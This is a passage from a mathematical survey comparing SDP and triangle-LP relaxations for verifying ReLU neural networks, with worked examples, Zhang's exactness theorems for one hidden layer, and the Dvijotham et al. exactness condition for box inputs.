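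For example, let l = −1 and u = 3, and maximise z − 0.75x. The chord is z = 0.75(x + 1), so the objective is 0.75 everywhere on it, and this is the LP bound. The bound is exact because the neuron attains 0.75 at both ends of the interval, as 0 + 0.75 at x = −1 and as 3 − 2.25 at x = 3. The SDP bound is looser. At x = 0.5 the square root is √(1 + 3) = 2, so the output can reach 1.25 and the objective can reach 1.25 − 0.375 = 0.875. The Gram vectors **e** = (1, 0), **x** ≈ (0.5, 1.936) and **z** ≈ (1.25, 0.968) attain this value. The excess of 0.125 is the largest that the formula allows for this interval.

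The term −0.75x can arise inside an ordinary network. Since x + 1 is never negative on this interval, ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1, and the two-neuron network with output

ReLU(x) − 0.75 · ReLU(x + 1)

poses the same problem shifted by 0.75. Its true maximum is 0, which is also the LP's value, while the plain SDP gives 0.125. If the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 0.1, the LP succeeds and the plain SDP fails. Looseness of this kind led Batten and colleagues to add linear cuts based on the triangle to the SDP in 2021, as *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) recounts.

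The bulge does not always affect the bound. If the objective is z alone, the SDP's value is the maximum height of its boundary. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the boundary peaks before the end point x = u only if l < −3u. When l ≥ −3u, the maximum is therefore at x = u, where the boundary meets the ReLU, and the plain SDP is exact. For the interval [−5, 1], the SDP gives 1.125 at x = 0.25, although the output never exceeds 1.

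*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) proves that the DeepSDP relaxation is exact for a single neuron with an output-only objective if the midpoint of the neuron's interval is nonnegative, that is, if l ≥ −u. This agrees with the calculation above. DeepSDP is a semidefinite verifier that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, and its constraints for one neuron amount to those of the plain SDP. The boundary formula extends the exact range to l = −3u.

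The same boundary applies to a neuron with several inputs in a box, even though the SDP then has interval constraints only on the inputs. Let y be the weighted sum that enters the neuron, with limits L and U. The part of **xⱼ** perpendicular to **e** has squared length at most (xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ), and the perpendicular part of **y** is longest when the weighted perpendicular parts of the inputs all point in the same direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its squared length is at most (y − L)(U − y). Adding y² bounds the squared length of **y** by (L + U)y − LU, as before. The vector **y** can reach this bound when every input is the same fraction of the way from the end of its interval that minimises y to the end that maximises y.

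### Stable neurons

A neuron whose input lies between 1 and 3 simply passes the input through. On such an interval the chord joins (1, 1) to (3, 3), so together with z ≥ x it forces z = x, and the triangle LP is exact. The plain SDP has no chord. At x = 2 its boundary formula, which holds for stable intervals too, gives

(2 + √(4 · 2 − 3))/2 = (2 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.118,

so the SDP allows an output of 2.118 where the network computes 2. The largest excess on this interval is 0.125, at x = 1.75. For l ≥ 0 in general, it is (u − l)²/(8(u + l)), which shrinks as the interval moves away from zero. On [10, 12], for example, it is about 0.023.

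This happens because the sphere depends only on the vector **x**, not on whether x can change sign. For any neuron, stable or not, the top of the sphere lies (|**x**| − |x|)/2 above the true output. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) likewise bounds the error in each activation by the height of the spherical cap.

Inactive neurons have the same defect. On [−3, −1] the true output is always 0, but the SDP allows 0.125 at x = −1.75. This error is more harmful than the one on an active neuron because it loosens the bound even when the objective is z alone. For that objective, the SDP is exact for the active neuron because its boundary peaks at x = u. For the inactive neuron, it gives a bound of 0.125 instead of 0.

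The triangle LP is exact on every neuron that its layer bounds prove stable, whereas the plain SDP still relaxes each of these neurons to a cap-shaped region. This difference matters most in networks where few neurons switch between active and inactive.

A verifier can avoid this loss by removing stable neurons before relaxing the network, as Azuma and colleagues do in their 2026 paper. The weights of the active neurons then form a linear term in the network's inputs, and only unstable neurons keep quadratic constraints. This makes both relaxations exact on stable neurons, but the objective now contains the inputs as well as the outputs of the unstable neurons.

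### Neurons that share no inputs

The triangle LP is exact for a network with one hidden layer if the input set is a box, no two hidden neurons use the same input coordinate, and the objective is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. No SDP can improve on the LP in this case.

1. The value yᵢ that enters neuron i depends only on that neuron's own inputs, and a box lets each group of inputs vary independently. The values y₁, …, yₘ can therefore take every combination within their intervals.
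2. The constraints of the LP split into one triangle per neuron, and the objective is a sum with one term cᵢzᵢ per neuron. The LP's maximum is thus the sum of the separate maxima over the triangles.
3. A linear function on a triangle is largest at a corner, and all three corners, (lᵢ, 0), (0, 0) and (uᵢ, uᵢ), lie on the ReLU's graph. Some setting of neuron i's inputs produces the corner in question. Since the groups do not overlap, these settings combine into one input, at which the network attains the LP's value.

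For ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1], the LP upper bound is 1 + 1 = 2, which the network reaches at (1, 1).

The argument still works if the objective also contains the values yᵢ, because Salman and colleagues prove more generally that the triangles together form the convex hull of a whole ReLU layer if the values entering the layer range over a full box. Linear bounds that need no LP solver are exact here too. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that α-CROWN finds the exact optimum of a ReLU objective over a box, because the objective separates into one term per neuron. α-CROWN's looseness comes from enclosing the true set of values in a box, but that set is already a box when the neurons share no inputs and the input set is a box.

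The plain SDP can be looser than the LP for separate neurons. The perpendicular parts of vectors for different neurons do not affect each other, so the SDP's value is the sum of its one-neuron values. It is exact if lᵢ ≥ −3uᵢ for every neuron with a positive output weight, where [lᵢ, uᵢ] is the neuron's input interval. For ten separate neurons with intervals [−5, 1] and output weights of 1, the LP gives the true maximum of 10, while the plain SDP gives 11.25.

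The result depends on the shape of the input set. Suppose the inputs to ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) lie in the unit disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 instead of a square. The neurons still share no inputs, but x₁ and x₂ can no longer both be 1, and the true maximum of the sum of the outputs is √2 ≈ 1.414. The chords give an upper bound of 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which reaches 1.707 on the disc. The SDP requires |**x₁**|² + |**x₂**|² ≤ 1, so |**x₁**| + |**x₂**| and x₁ + x₂ are each at most √2. By the sphere limit, the SDP value is half the sum of these two quantities at their maximum, which is √2, so the SDP is exact. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses this pair of neurons to show that a linear bound derived from an SDP can be tighter by a factor of √2 than the best linear bound over the surrounding square.

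The condition on the objective matters as well. With x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], consider

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − x₂ = max(x₁, −x₂),

which is at most 1. There is only one neuron, so nothing shares its inputs except the objective. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 the value entering the neuron is 0, the chord allows an output of 1, and the LP's value is 2. For the SDP, the sphere limit and the fact that x₁ − x₂ is at most the length of **x₁** − **x₂** give

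objective ≤ (|**x₁** − **x₂**| + |**x₁** + **x₂**|)/2 ≤ √2,

where the last step is the coupling inequality from the earlier example with two neurons. The vectors **x₁** = (1, 1)/√2 and **x₂** = (−1, 1)/√2 attain √2, so the SDP lies between the truth and the LP.

For a single ReLU, the triangle is the convex hull of the pairs (y, z), where y = x₁ + x₂, but an objective that contains x₂ separately depends on more than y. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues close this gap with inequalities over a neuron's separate inputs. A separate x₂ term can arise when a verifier removes a stable neuron. For example, the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂ + 1) has one unstable neuron and one active neuron, and removing the active one gives the problem above, lowered by 1. The LP can therefore also be loose when an unstable neuron shares inputs with a stable one.

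### A rule of thumb and its limits

Together with Proposition 1, these cases suggest that the SDP gains over the triangle LP when many unstable neurons depend on the same inputs and their intervals are roughly symmetric. To see how much symmetry is necessary, add a bias β to both neurons of the earlier example and maximise

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + β) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + β)

over x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Each neuron then has the interval [β − 2, β + 2] and is unstable for β between −2 and 2. Adding the chords gives an LP value of 3 + 1.5β. The coupling inequality gives an SDP value of 1 + β + √(1 + (1 + β)²) for β ≥ −1 and 1/|β| for β < −1.

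| β | Interval of each neuron | True maximum | Plain SDP | Triangle LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.9 | [−3.9, 0.1] | 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.15 |
| −1 | [−3, 1] | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | [−2, 2] | 2 | 2.414 | 3 |
| 1 | [−1, 3] | 4 | 4.236 | 4.5 |
| 1.9 | [−0.1, 3.9] | 5.8 | 5.968 | 5.85 |

The SDP is tighter for β between about −1.58 and 1.63. At the upper end of this range the interval is [−0.37, 3.63], with a positive side about ten times as long as its negative side. So, at least for two neurons, the SDP can be tighter even when the interval is far from symmetric. Perfect symmetry is not the SDP's best case, because at β = −1 the SDP is exact while the LP overestimates the maximum by 50%. The LP is tighter only when the neurons are close to stable. At β = −1.9, the SDP's bound is more than five times the true maximum.

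The plain SDP is not always tighter than the triangle LP when neurons share inputs. In a network with one hidden layer and a single input x, it is never tighter, whatever the number of neurons, their weights and their biases. At a given x, the LP lets each neuron's output lie anywhere between the ReLU and the chord. The SDP lets it lie anywhere between the ReLU and an upper limit that is never below the chord. Representing x by the longest permitted vector **x** raises this limit to its maximum for every neuron at once, so all the outputs can reach their upper limits together. The SDP therefore allows every combination of outputs that the LP allows.

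With one input and positive output weights, the LP is exact. Each neuron's input reaches an end of its interval when x does, and there the chord equals the ReLU. The weighted sum of the chords is linear in x, so its maximum is also at an end of x's interval. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves the related result that every convex piecewise-linear function of one input can be represented by a finite ReLU network on which the triangle relaxation is precise. For the SDP to be tighter, the neurons must combine several inputs in different ways, as x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ do.

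The rule omits the signs of the output weights, which also matter. If every output weight is negative, maximising the objective pushes each ReLU output z down until it meets z ≥ 0 or z ≥ y, where y is the neuron's input. Both relaxations include these constraints, so both are exact for one hidden layer, however many unstable neurons share inputs. The SDP can improve on the LP only through neurons whose outputs the objective pushes up.

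The rule's conditions are not necessary either. The SDP improved on the LP with a single unstable neuron when the objective contained one of its inputs, and with no shared inputs when the input set was a disc. The rule is a heuristic for networks between the provable cases, such as a trained classifier with many inputs, output weights of both signs and intervals of varied shapes. It also comes from networks with one hidden layer, and in deeper networks the intervals and errors of one layer carry over into the next.

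## Exactness for one hidden layer and the rank-one condition (2020)

The plain SDP was exact in some of the small examples, such as a single neuron with l ≥ −3u and the two biased neurons with β = −1. Showing this required computing both the bound and the true maximum, which is impossible for a network too large to solve exactly. Zhang looked for conditions on the weights and the input that predict exactness. He obtained a complete answer for one neuron and a partial one for one hidden layer, but for a problem that differs from the verification problem.

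### Zhang's problems (A) and (B)

Zhang fixes the outcome and asks how far the input must move to reach it. Let x̂ be a correctly classified input and let f(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer. A wrong class overtakes the true one when w · f(x) + b ≤ 0, where w and b come from subtracting the wrong class's score from the true class's. Problem (A) is to

minimise ‖x − x̂‖ subject to w · f(x) + b ≤ 0.

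The solution of (A) is the nearest adversarial example for that class, and its value d* is the Euclidean distance from x̂ to that example. Because (A) is a minimisation, the SDP gives a lower bound on d*, and larger bounds are tighter. The bound exceeds r exactly when the SDP over the ball of radius r around x̂ proves that the worst-case margin is negative, so (A) is another form of the verification problem for ℓ2 perturbations.

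Problem (B) replaces the condition on the class with a target ẑ for the activations and a radius ρ:

minimise ‖x − x̂‖ subject to ‖f(x) − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ.

If the ball around ẑ lies inside the half-space w · z + b ≤ 0 and touches its boundary, every input that satisfies (B) is an adversarial example, so the value L* of (B) is at least d*. As ρ grows, the ball fills the half-space and L* falls to d*.

At a finite ρ, an exact solution of (B) gives an attack and an upper bound on d*. A robustness certificate is a lower bound on d*, so it has to come from (A). Zhang turned to (B) because he found the SDP for (A) often loose in practice, and both of his exactness theorems concern (B).

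His SDP also has no interval constraints, because (B) has no input box, and it uses the ReLU constraint in its inequality form, z(z − x) ≤ 0.

### Collinearity and uniqueness

The rank-one condition is that all Gram vectors lie on the line through **e**. Zhang shows that for a ReLU network it is enough to check the input vectors. Suppose the vector entering a neuron is α**e** for some number α. The ReLU constraints are then **z** · **e** ≥ max(α, 0) and |**z**|² ≤ α(**z** · **e**). If α is negative, the right side of the second constraint is at most zero, so **z** is the zero vector. Otherwise |**z**|² ≤ α(**z** · **e**) ≤ (**z** · **e**)², so **z** is no longer than its component along **e** and must lie on the line through **e**. The same argument applies at each layer, so if the input vectors are collinear with **e**, the whole solution has rank one.

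Zhang calls the SDP tight only if its rank-one solution is also unique. This is stricter than asking for the right bound. The two neurons with β = −1 show the difference. Their total output,

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1),

has its maximum of 1 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the SDP bound is also 1. Each of these inputs yields a rank-one solution of the SDP. The average of the two matrices is a solution as well, but it has rank two, and the input it contains is (1, 0), where the network outputs 0. Interior-point methods, the standard solvers for small SDPs, converge to a solution of the highest possible rank. They would therefore return the correct bound without an input that attains it. Since Zhang wants both, he excludes such cases.

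Requiring uniqueness also simplifies the criterion, because the average of two different rank-one solutions always has rank two. The SDP therefore has a unique rank-one solution exactly when every optimal set of Gram vectors is collinear with **e**. Azuma and colleagues later reused the collinearity criterion for box inputs, but they require only that a rank-one solution exist.

### The proof for one neuron

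With one neuron, problem (B) is to find the smallest |x − x̂| for which |ReLU(x) − ẑ| ≤ ρ, which can be done by hand. For example, if x̂ = −1, ẑ = 1 and ρ = 0.75, the output must be at least 0.25, so x must rise to 0.25 and the distance is 1.25. Whether the SDP gives the same answer requires a proof. In terms of Gram vectors, the SDP minimises |**x** − x̂**e**| subject to the ReLU constraints and |**z** − ẑ**e**| ≤ ρ. Zhang solves it by choosing **z** first and then **x**.

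1. *Projection onto a spherical cap.* For a given **x**, the ReLU constraints confine **z** to a cap of the ball with centre **x**/2 and radius |**x**|/2. The best choice of **z** is the point of the cap nearest to ẑ**e**. If ẑ is larger than max(x, 0), where x = **x** · **e**, this is the point where the line from ẑ**e** to the centre meets the sphere, at distance |ẑ**e** − **x**/2| − |**x**|/2. If ẑ is smaller, the nearest point is max(x, 0)**e**, directly above ẑ**e**.
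2. *The hyperboloid.* The vector **x** is acceptable if this distance is at most ρ. For ẑ > ρ, doubling the first formula gives the condition |2ẑ**e** − **x**| − |**x**| ≤ 2ρ. The points whose distances to two fixed points differ by a constant form a hyperboloid, here with foci at the origin and at 2ẑ**e**. With **e** pointing upwards, the surface is a dome whose top is (ẑ − ρ)**e**, and the condition excludes everything beneath it. (The other requirement, x ≤ ẑ + ρ, keeps the output from overshooting the target.)
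3. *Projection onto the hyperboloid.* The SDP bound is the distance from x̂**e** to the nearest acceptable point. If x̂ < ẑ − ρ, the point x̂**e** lies beneath the dome, on its axis. The top of the dome corresponds to the real input ẑ − ρ, whereas every other point of the surface leans away from **e**. The SDP is therefore exact only if the top is the nearest point, which is to say that the projection lands on the hyperboloid's major axis.

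Near its top the dome curves like a sphere of radius (ẑ² − ρ²)/ρ. From a point on the axis within that distance of the top, the top is the nearest part of the dome. From farther down, the sides are nearer. The condition (ẑ − ρ) − x̂ < (ẑ² − ρ²)/ρ simplifies to

ẑ − x̂ < ẑ²/ρ,

which is Zhang's criterion. He derives it from the S-lemma, a theorem stating that a problem with a quadratic objective and a single quadratic constraint has the same value as its dual.

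If ρ ≥ |ẑ|, there is no dome, because the distances to the two foci cannot differ by more than the distance 2|ẑ| between them. The nearest acceptable point then always lies on the axis. Theorem 2.1 combines the cases. The SDP for one neuron is exact if and only if

- ρ ≥ |ẑ|, or
- ρ < ẑ/(1 − min(0, x̂/ẑ)).

For x̂ ≥ 0 the second condition is ρ < ẑ, so the SDP is exact for every ρ. It can be inexact only when the neuron is off at x̂ and must be on at the target. With ẑ = 1 and x̂ < 0, it is inexact for 1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < 1, and this range widens as x̂ moves away from zero.

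For x̂ = −1 the band runs from 0.5 to 1, and ρ = 0.75 lies inside it. Write u for the coordinate of **x** along **e** and v for the length of its perpendicular part. On the dome,

v² = (7/9)(u − 1)² − 7/16.

The squared distance from −**e** is (u + 1)² + v², which is smallest at u = −1/8, where it equals 21/16. The SDP bound is therefore √21/4 ≈ 1.146, while the true distance is 1.25. The minimum is attained at **x** = (−1, √35)/8 and **z** = (7, √35)/24. These vectors satisfy the ReLU equation, since |**z**|² and **z** · **x** are both 7/48, and **z** is 0.75 away from **e**. In this solution, the input is −0.125 and the output is about 0.292, although the network outputs 0 at that input.

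The same calculation gives a bound of √(3(1 − ρ²)) throughout the band, while the true distance is 2 − ρ.

| ρ | True distance | SDP bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.146 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.755 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At ρ = 0.5 the values still agree, although the theorem's strict inequality excludes this endpoint. The true distance jumps from 1 to 0 at ρ = 1, where an output of zero becomes acceptable and x̂ no longer has to move. The SDP bound is continuous in ρ, so it must approach 0 as ρ approaches 1 from below. The SDP can therefore underestimate the distance by an arbitrarily large factor even for one neuron.

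A referee of Zhang's paper objected that the inequality form of the ReLU constraint might change the result, and that the result does not use layer bounds, which usually matter a great deal. For one hidden layer, the equality form accepts the same vectors **x** as the inequality form, because the nearest point of the cap always satisfies the ReLU equation. Layer bounds would not necessarily help, because the false solution for ρ = 0.75 also satisfies the interval constraints for x in [−1, 1] and z in [0, 1].

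### Problem (A) for one neuron

The one-neuron analysis carries over to (A). Let ρ and ẑ grow together so that t = ẑ − ρ stays fixed and positive. In the limit, (B) becomes the problem of raising ReLU(x) to at least t. The dome turns into a paraboloid, its radius of curvature at the top tends to 2t, and the condition for exactness becomes x̂ ≥ −t. If x̂ lies below −t, the values are

true distance = t + |x̂|,

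SDP bound = 2√(t|x̂|).

For x̂ = −1 and t = 0.25 these are 1.25 and 1.

This is the earlier result for an asymmetric interval in reverse. An interval centred at x̂ with upper end u = t has lower end l = 2x̂ − t, so x̂ ≥ −t is equivalent to l ≥ −3u.

### The theorem for one hidden layer

For a layer ReLU(Wx) with m neurons, the SDP has one dome constraint per neuron, on its input vector **yᵢ** = ∑ Wᵢⱼ**xⱼ**. The neurons share the allowance ρ, so neuron i may miss its target by ρᵢ as long as ∑ρᵢ² ≤ ρ². The SDP minimizes how far the points x̂ⱼ**e** must jointly move to put every **yᵢ** outside its dome.

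Leaning the input vectors away from **e** adds the squared length of their perpendicular parts to the objective, but it also moves each **yᵢ** sideways to where its dome is lower. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the objective falls if that constraint is loosened slightly. If all the multipliers are small, leaning adds more to the objective than it saves, so the vectors stay on the axis. Zhang bounds the multipliers using the inverse of WWᵀ, which converts a required change in the values entering the neurons into the corresponding change of input. The S-lemma loses some precision with several constraints, so the result is only a sufficient condition.

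Theorem 2.2 uses two quantities. The smallest target activation is ẑ_min = minᵢ ẑᵢ, and

κ = ‖W‖² · ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖_∞,

where ‖W‖ is the operator norm and ‖·‖_∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The SDP for (B) is exact if either

- ρ ≥ ‖ReLU(Wx̂) − ẑ‖, or
- ρ < ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ)) and every entry of Wx̂ − ẑ has absolute value below ẑ_min²/(2ρκ).

The first case is trivial, because x̂ already meets the target and the distance is zero. Two neurons with inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ illustrate the second. Here WWᵀ is twice the identity matrix and ‖W‖² = 2, so κ = 1. With x̂ = (0, 0), ẑ = (1, 1) and ρ = 0.2, ρ is below 1/4 and the entries of Wx̂ − ẑ have absolute value 1, which is below 2.5. The theorem therefore applies, and the SDP returns the true distance, 1 − 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.859.

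Zhang describes the assumptions as mild, but they are restrictive in several ways.

- WWᵀ must have an inverse. It is an m × m matrix whose rank is at most the number of inputs, so the layer cannot have more neurons than inputs, and the rows of W must be linearly independent. Even the small dense networks in Zhang's own experiments, with 49 inputs and 50 neurons in the first layer, fall outside the theorem, although the SDP over that layer was often exact.
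- κ is at least the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of W. For a large random matrix with four times as many inputs as neurons, this is about 9, which already limits ρ to a twentieth of ẑ_min. The limit tightens further as the number of neurons approaches the number of inputs.
- Since κ is never below 1, ρ must be less than a quarter of ẑ_min. Every neuron is then active at every input that meets the target, so ReLU(Wx) can be replaced by Wx. What remains is to minimise ‖x − x̂‖ subject to ‖Wx − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ, a convex problem that needs no relaxation.

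The theorem is not trivial, because the SDP is loose in the one-neuron example with ρ = 0.75 even though the neuron there is also active at every acceptable input. But the theorem covers only instances where every neuron's phase is known in advance, and verification is hard because the phases are not known.

The theorem also does not cover problem (A). When the ball touches the half-space from inside, ẑ has length at most ρ + |b|/‖w‖, so the requirement ρ < ẑ_min/4 can hold only while ρ < |b|/(3‖w‖). It fails long before the ball fills the half-space. The trivial case cannot help, because it would mean x̂ is already misclassified. Zhang shows that if the SDP for (A) is exact, the SDP for (B) becomes exact as ρ tends to infinity, but he notes that the converse can fail.

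### Is the SDP exact for one hidden layer?

Readers of Zhang's paper have tended to leave out the conditions on its result. One referee summarises it as a proof that the relaxation is "tight for one-layer neural nets", and another says much the same. As a statement about verification, this is false. The two-neuron network has one hidden layer, and its true maximum over the box [−1, 1]² is 2, while the plain SDP gives an upper bound of 2.414. Equivalently, the smallest ℓ∞ change from the origin that brings z₁ + z₂ to 2 is 1, but the SDP gives a lower bound of only 2/2.414 ≈ 0.828. In the ℓ2 version of problem (A), there is a gap even with a single neuron. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021), which also works with one hidden layer, treats as the general case an SDP solution that has rank above one and leaves a relaxation error.

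The same two-neuron network appears in the example where Theorem 2.2 guarantees exactness and in the one where the SDP overestimates by 21%. Whether the SDP is exact therefore depends on the objective, the input set and the point at which the network attains its optimum, as well as on the network itself.

### A condition for box inputs

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, work directly on the verification problem: maximise c · z over a box, where z = ReLU(Wx + b) and input j can vary by εⱼ on either side of its centre. Their condition refers to a candidate worst input x*, which must be a local maximum. It uses two properties of the network at that point. The margin of linearity sᵢ = |(Wx* + b)ᵢ| measures how far neuron i is from switching phase, and it must be positive for every neuron. The gradient g is the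 slope of the output with respect to each input. If the matrix

diag(|gⱼ|/εⱼ) − Wᵀ diag(max(cᵢ, 0)/(2sᵢ)) W

is positive semidefinite, x* is the global maximum and the SDP bound equals the network's output there.

The proof constructs an upper bound and shows that x* attains it. Take one neuron with interval [−1, 1] and objective z. On every real execution z(x − z) is zero and 1 − x² is not negative, so adding multiples of them to the objective can only raise it:

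z ≤ z + z(x − z) + ½(1 − x²) = 1 − ½(x − z)² − ½(1 − z)² ≤ 1.

The network reaches 1 at x = 1, so the bound is exact. In general, Dvijotham and colleagues multiply the ReLU equation of neuron i by max(cᵢ, 0)/sᵢ and the interval constraint of input j by |gⱼ|/(2εⱼ), and add suitable multiples of the linear ReLU constraints. The resulting quadratic function has zero slope at x* and equals the network's output there. The matrix condition makes this function concave, so x* maximizes it. The dual of the SDP can also produce any bound of this kind.

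For a single neuron with l < 0 < u and c = 1, the candidate is x* = u, with g = 1, s = u and ε = (u − l)/2. The condition becomes 2/(u − l) ≥ 1/(2u), or l ≥ −3u, which holds if and only if the plain SDP is exact.

The condition is equally sharp for the two neurons with bias β, where the SDP is exact at β = −1 and loose at every other β between −2 and 2. When −2 < β < 0, the input (1, 1) is a maximum, with gradient (1, 1) and margins 2 + β and |β|. The condition requires both margins to be at least 1, which happens only at β = −1. When β ≥ 0, every input with x₁ = 1 is a maximum, the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero, and the condition fails.

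The role of the gradient becomes clearer when the condition is applied to one neuron at a time. A neuron with cᵢ > 0 must satisfy

sᵢ ≥ (cᵢ/2) ∑ⱼ Wᵢⱼ² εⱼ/|gⱼ|.

A neuron needs a larger margin when the box is wide, a weight is large, or an input has little influence on the output. Neurons with negative output weights impose no condition, which is consistent with the SDP being exact when all output weights are negative. Dvijotham and colleagues summarise the condition similarly. The gradient times the margin, each normalised by the largest singular value of W, must be at least the degree of nonconvexity times the perturbation size.

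The two analyses compare as follows.

| | Zhang, Theorem 2.2 | Dvijotham and colleagues, Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Smallest ℓ2 change that reaches a target | Largest output over a box |
| Restriction on W | Independent rows, so no more neurons than inputs | None |
| Unstable neurons | All must be active at the target | Allowed, if far enough from switching at the worst input |
| What one must know beforehand | W, x̂, ẑ and ρ | A local maximum x*, with its gradient and margins |
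| Meaning of exactness | Correct bound and a unique solution | Correct bound |

Zhang learned of the other paper only after submitting his own, and describes it as studying the same SDP for problem (A) with the ℓ∞ norm instead of the Euclidean norm. The other paper is more useful for verification because its condition covers the linear objectives and box inputs that certificates use. It also classifies the bound at β = −1 as correct, whereas Zhang's definition of tightness excludes that bound because there are two solutions.

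Checking the condition requires x*, but an attack such as projected gradient descent can propose a local maximum as a candidate. The check then takes a single eigenvalue computation on a matrix with one row per input. If the check succeeds, it proves that the attack found the worst input, so there is no need to solve the SDP. If it fails, the SDP may still be exact, since the condition is only sufficient.

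It is less clear how often trained networks meet the condition. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, makes it more linear around those inputs and so should increase the margins. Their experiments measure certified error rates, not whether the condition holds. In image classifiers, many pixels have almost no influence on a given classification margin. Each such pixel has a small |gⱼ|, which requires a large margin at every neuron that gives the pixel a sizeable weight, so the condition is probably hard to meet exactly on large networks and large boxes.

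Their algorithm, PGD-SDP, runs a subgradient method on the dual and replaces the semidefinite constraint with diagonal dominance, which requires each diagonal entry to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Diagonal dominance is quicker to check but stricter, so the algorithm's bound can be looser than the SDP's. The bound is still exact whenever the matrix in the condition above is diagonally dominant. Dvijotham and colleagues also extend the exactness condition to deeper networks, where a similar inequality must hold at every layer and each hidden layer's margins must be split between the inequalities above and below it.

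## Networks with several hidden layers (2018–2025)

In a deeper network, the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. If an output vector is not aligned with **e**, the sphere for the next neuron is too large, and that neuron's output can be too high. The plain SDP can therefore be loose on a deep network even if it is exact on the first layer alone.

### Two ReLUs in a row

The network ReLU(ReLU(x)) computes the same function as a single ReLU, because the second ReLU leaves nonnegative inputs unchanged. Any difference between the bounds for the two networks must come from the relaxation. Let x range over [−1, 1], let z = ReLU(x) and y = ReLU(z), and maximise y − x/2. The true maximum is 0.5, reached at x = −1 and x = 1. The triangle LP is exact, since the chord for the first ReLU gives z ≤ (x + 1)/2 and the second ReLU is stable (z ≥ 0), so y = z. For a single ReLU, the plain SDP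 bound on z − x/2 is also exact, because the interval is symmetric, which makes the SDP's upper limit on z coincide with the chord.

With both ReLUs, the sphere limit applies twice. For the second neuron it reads

**y** · **e** ≤ (**z** · **e** + |**z**|)/2.

The layer bound 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 becomes |**z**|² ≤ **z** · **e**. Write s for **z** · **e**. The first neuron allows s ≤ (x + 1)/2, so −x/2 is at most ½ − s, and

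objective ≤ (s + √s)/2 + ½ − s = ½ + (√s − s)/2.

The right side is largest at s = ¼, where it equals 0.625. The vectors **e** = (1, 0), **x** = (−½, √3/2), **z** = (¼, √3/4) and **y** = (3/8, √3/8) attain this value. In this false solution, the second ReLU receives 0.25 and outputs 0.375. The excess of 0.125 is the largest error the plain SDP can make on a stable neuron with interval [0, 1].

Without the layer bound, the SDP value rises to √2/2 ≈ 0.707. To see this, let **v** = **z** − **x** be the vector for the negative part, the amount by which the first ReLU's output exceeds its input. The ReLU equation makes **z** and **v** perpendicular, so by Pythagoras |**z**|² + |**v**|² = |**x**|² ≤ 1. Then

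objective ≤ (**z** · **e** + |**z**| − **x** · **e**)/2 = (|**z**| + **v** · **e**)/2 ≤ (|**z**| + |**v**|)/2 ≤ √2/2.

Equality holds for **x** = (−1, 1)/√2, **z** = (0, 1)/√2 and **y** = (1, 1)/(2√2). The first neuron then outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.354. The layer bound excludes this solution because, under that bound, a vector with **z** · **e** = 0 must have length zero.

Adding more ReLUs in a row leaves the function and its true maximum unchanged but makes the SDP looser. In the SDP, each ReLU can turn a vector through an angle φ towards **e**, which multiplies its length by cos φ. Several small turns shorten the vector less than one large turn of the same total angle, so with more ReLUs the vector can be longer when it gets close to **e**. For L ReLUs in a row, the SDP value without layer bounds is √(¼ + cos²ᴸ(90°/L)). With layer bounds, it is the maximum over α of ½ − cos²α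 + cos α · cosᴸ(α/L), where α is the angle between **z** and **e**.

| ReLUs in a row | True maximum and triangle LP | Plain SDP with layer bounds | Plain SDP without layer bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.820 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.723 | 1.015 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.118 |

A verifier that removes stable neurons would reduce the chain to one ReLU and recover 0.5. But the SDP can also be loose when no neuron is stable. If the second neuron computes y = ReLU(z − ¼), its input interval is [−¼, ¾], so it is unstable. For the objective y − 3x/8, the true optimum and the triangle LP bound are both 0.375, while the plain SDP with layer bounds gives 0.406. In both examples, adding the triangle's chord to the SDP closes the gap.

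### Zhang's argument: from a ball to a hyperboloid

Zhang explains the looseness with the same network, but for his problem (B), which is to find the smallest change to x̂ that brings the output within ρ of a target ẑ. If x̂ < 0 and ẑ > ρ, the true solution raises the input to ẑ − ρ, whether the network has one ReLU or two.

With one ReLU, the output vector **z** must lie in the ball of radius ρ around ẑ**e**. With two, this ball limits the second output **y** instead. Eliminating **y**, by projecting ẑ**e** onto the spherical cap as in the one-neuron proof, leaves a condition on **z**:

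|2ẑ**e** − **z**| − |**z**| ≤ 2ρ.

The same hyperboloid previously limited the input vector. The first layer's output must now lie outside the dome, so a nonconvex region replaces the convex ball.

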